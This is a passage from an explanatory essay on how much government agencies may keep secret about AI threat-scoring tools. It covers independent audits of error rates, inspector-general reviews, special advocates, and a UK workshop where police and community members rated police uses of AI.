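### How much has to stay secret?

Agencies have good reasons to hide some details. As with the Border Patrol's tips, people who know what raises a score can avoid it. Telling people whether they have been flagged can also be dangerous. If the members of a terrorist group could all ask, the group would send someone the software had missed.

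Neither reason justifies hiding the PPV. Sensitivity is a harder case, because a group that knew a screening system missed half of all threats might be more willing to risk detection. The agency could publish the PPV and let a cleared auditor see the sensitivity.

A cleared auditor, who may see classified material but does not work for the agency, could draw a random sample of flags, check what happened in each case and publish only the totals. A few hundred flags can be enough for a useful estimate of the PPV (see the section on testing). The auditor should choose the sample, because the agency could pick only its successes. Mackler argues for independent audits partly because DHS now decides which of its AI systems to withhold from the public. Records from a lawsuit show that ICE was using about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23.

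Inspectors general already have much of the access an auditor needs. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) describes how the US tax agency's watchdog examined five high-impact tools that help choose which cases the agency works on. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no records of data quality tests. Managers at the Small Business Administration told their inspector general that a tool for flagging possibly fraudulent loans was not high-impact. The inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, and the agency accepted all six resulting recommendations.

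These reviews show that an inspector can challenge an agency's classification of its own tools, which no member of the public could do with an unlisted pilot. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and the president can remove many of them, as President Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. Members of Congress demanded answers from DHS about its Palantir tools in a letter published by Rep. Goldman's office (2026), but they could not force the department to reply without the support of a committee.

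An audit shows the public how well a tool works in general, but a person the tool wrongly flags also needs someone to argue their case. In Britain and Canada, courts can appoint a special advocate, a cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and challenges it on the person's behalf. After seeing the evidence, the advocate usually can't discuss it with the person. This is a serious handicap, because only that person may know, for example, that a suspicious payment was for a cousin's wedding. British judges have therefore held that in cases about severe restrictions on liberty, the government must disclose enough of its case for the person to give their advocate useful instructions.

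A special advocate would also need the tool's error rates. Without them, the advocate could dispute the facts behind a score but not the claim that those facts predict violence, the same limit defendants face after *Loomis*. None of this helps people who never learn that a score affected them. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal partly solves this problem for surveillance by the intelligence services, because people can complain without first proving that anyone watched them. A similar body for threat scores could check an agency's records in private and order corrections.

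The agencies therefore have a strong case for keeping secret their detailed rules and the status of anyone under active investigation. Secrecy is a weak reason to avoid an audit, though, because auditors can keep secrets too. It is also hard to justify once the agency has acted openly against someone. A man turned away from a flight already knows something is wrong, and his lawyer could challenge the reasons without revealing who else is on the list.

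### Where a mixed panel drew the line

These rules mostly assume that an agency may score people if it does so carefully. Jorgensen and colleagues asked a broader group whether police should use such tools at all. In a one-day workshop in the UK, 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics discussed 13 uses of AI, with particular attention to racial bias. They worked in six mixed groups, each of which could rate a use as low risk, medium risk (acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or unacceptable.

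| Use | Low | Medium | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |

All four groups that rated individual risk assessment called it unacceptable, though not every group rated every use. They objected to the idea as well as to how police carry it out. They thought that bias was built into the data and asked whether a prediction would prevent any reoffending. Some suggested asking instead what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or a job.

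Jorgensen and colleagues overstate the agreement among participants when they say that three uses were rejected outright. Groups split over two of the three, and more groups accepted victim prediction with conditions than rejected it. The groups that accepted it saw it as a possible "second voice" alongside an officer's judgement, provided that officers stayed accountable for the decision.

Participants accepted hotspot maps more readily, though they worried about arrest data and didn't see more arrests as a worthwhile goal in itself. Most accepted facial recognition for serious crimes, but not for minor ones such as cannabis use. They also wanted police to be open about who is on the watchlist, where they use the cameras and how often the matches are right.

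The study is small, and its ratings cannot be taken as the public's view. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on race, so people who refuse to work with the police were absent. One author was also a paid contractor to the Metropolitan Police. Every group discussed the uses in the same order, which may have affected the ratings. Jorgensen and colleagues warn against applying the results to countries where police routinely carry guns, because a false alarm there could more easily end in a shooting.
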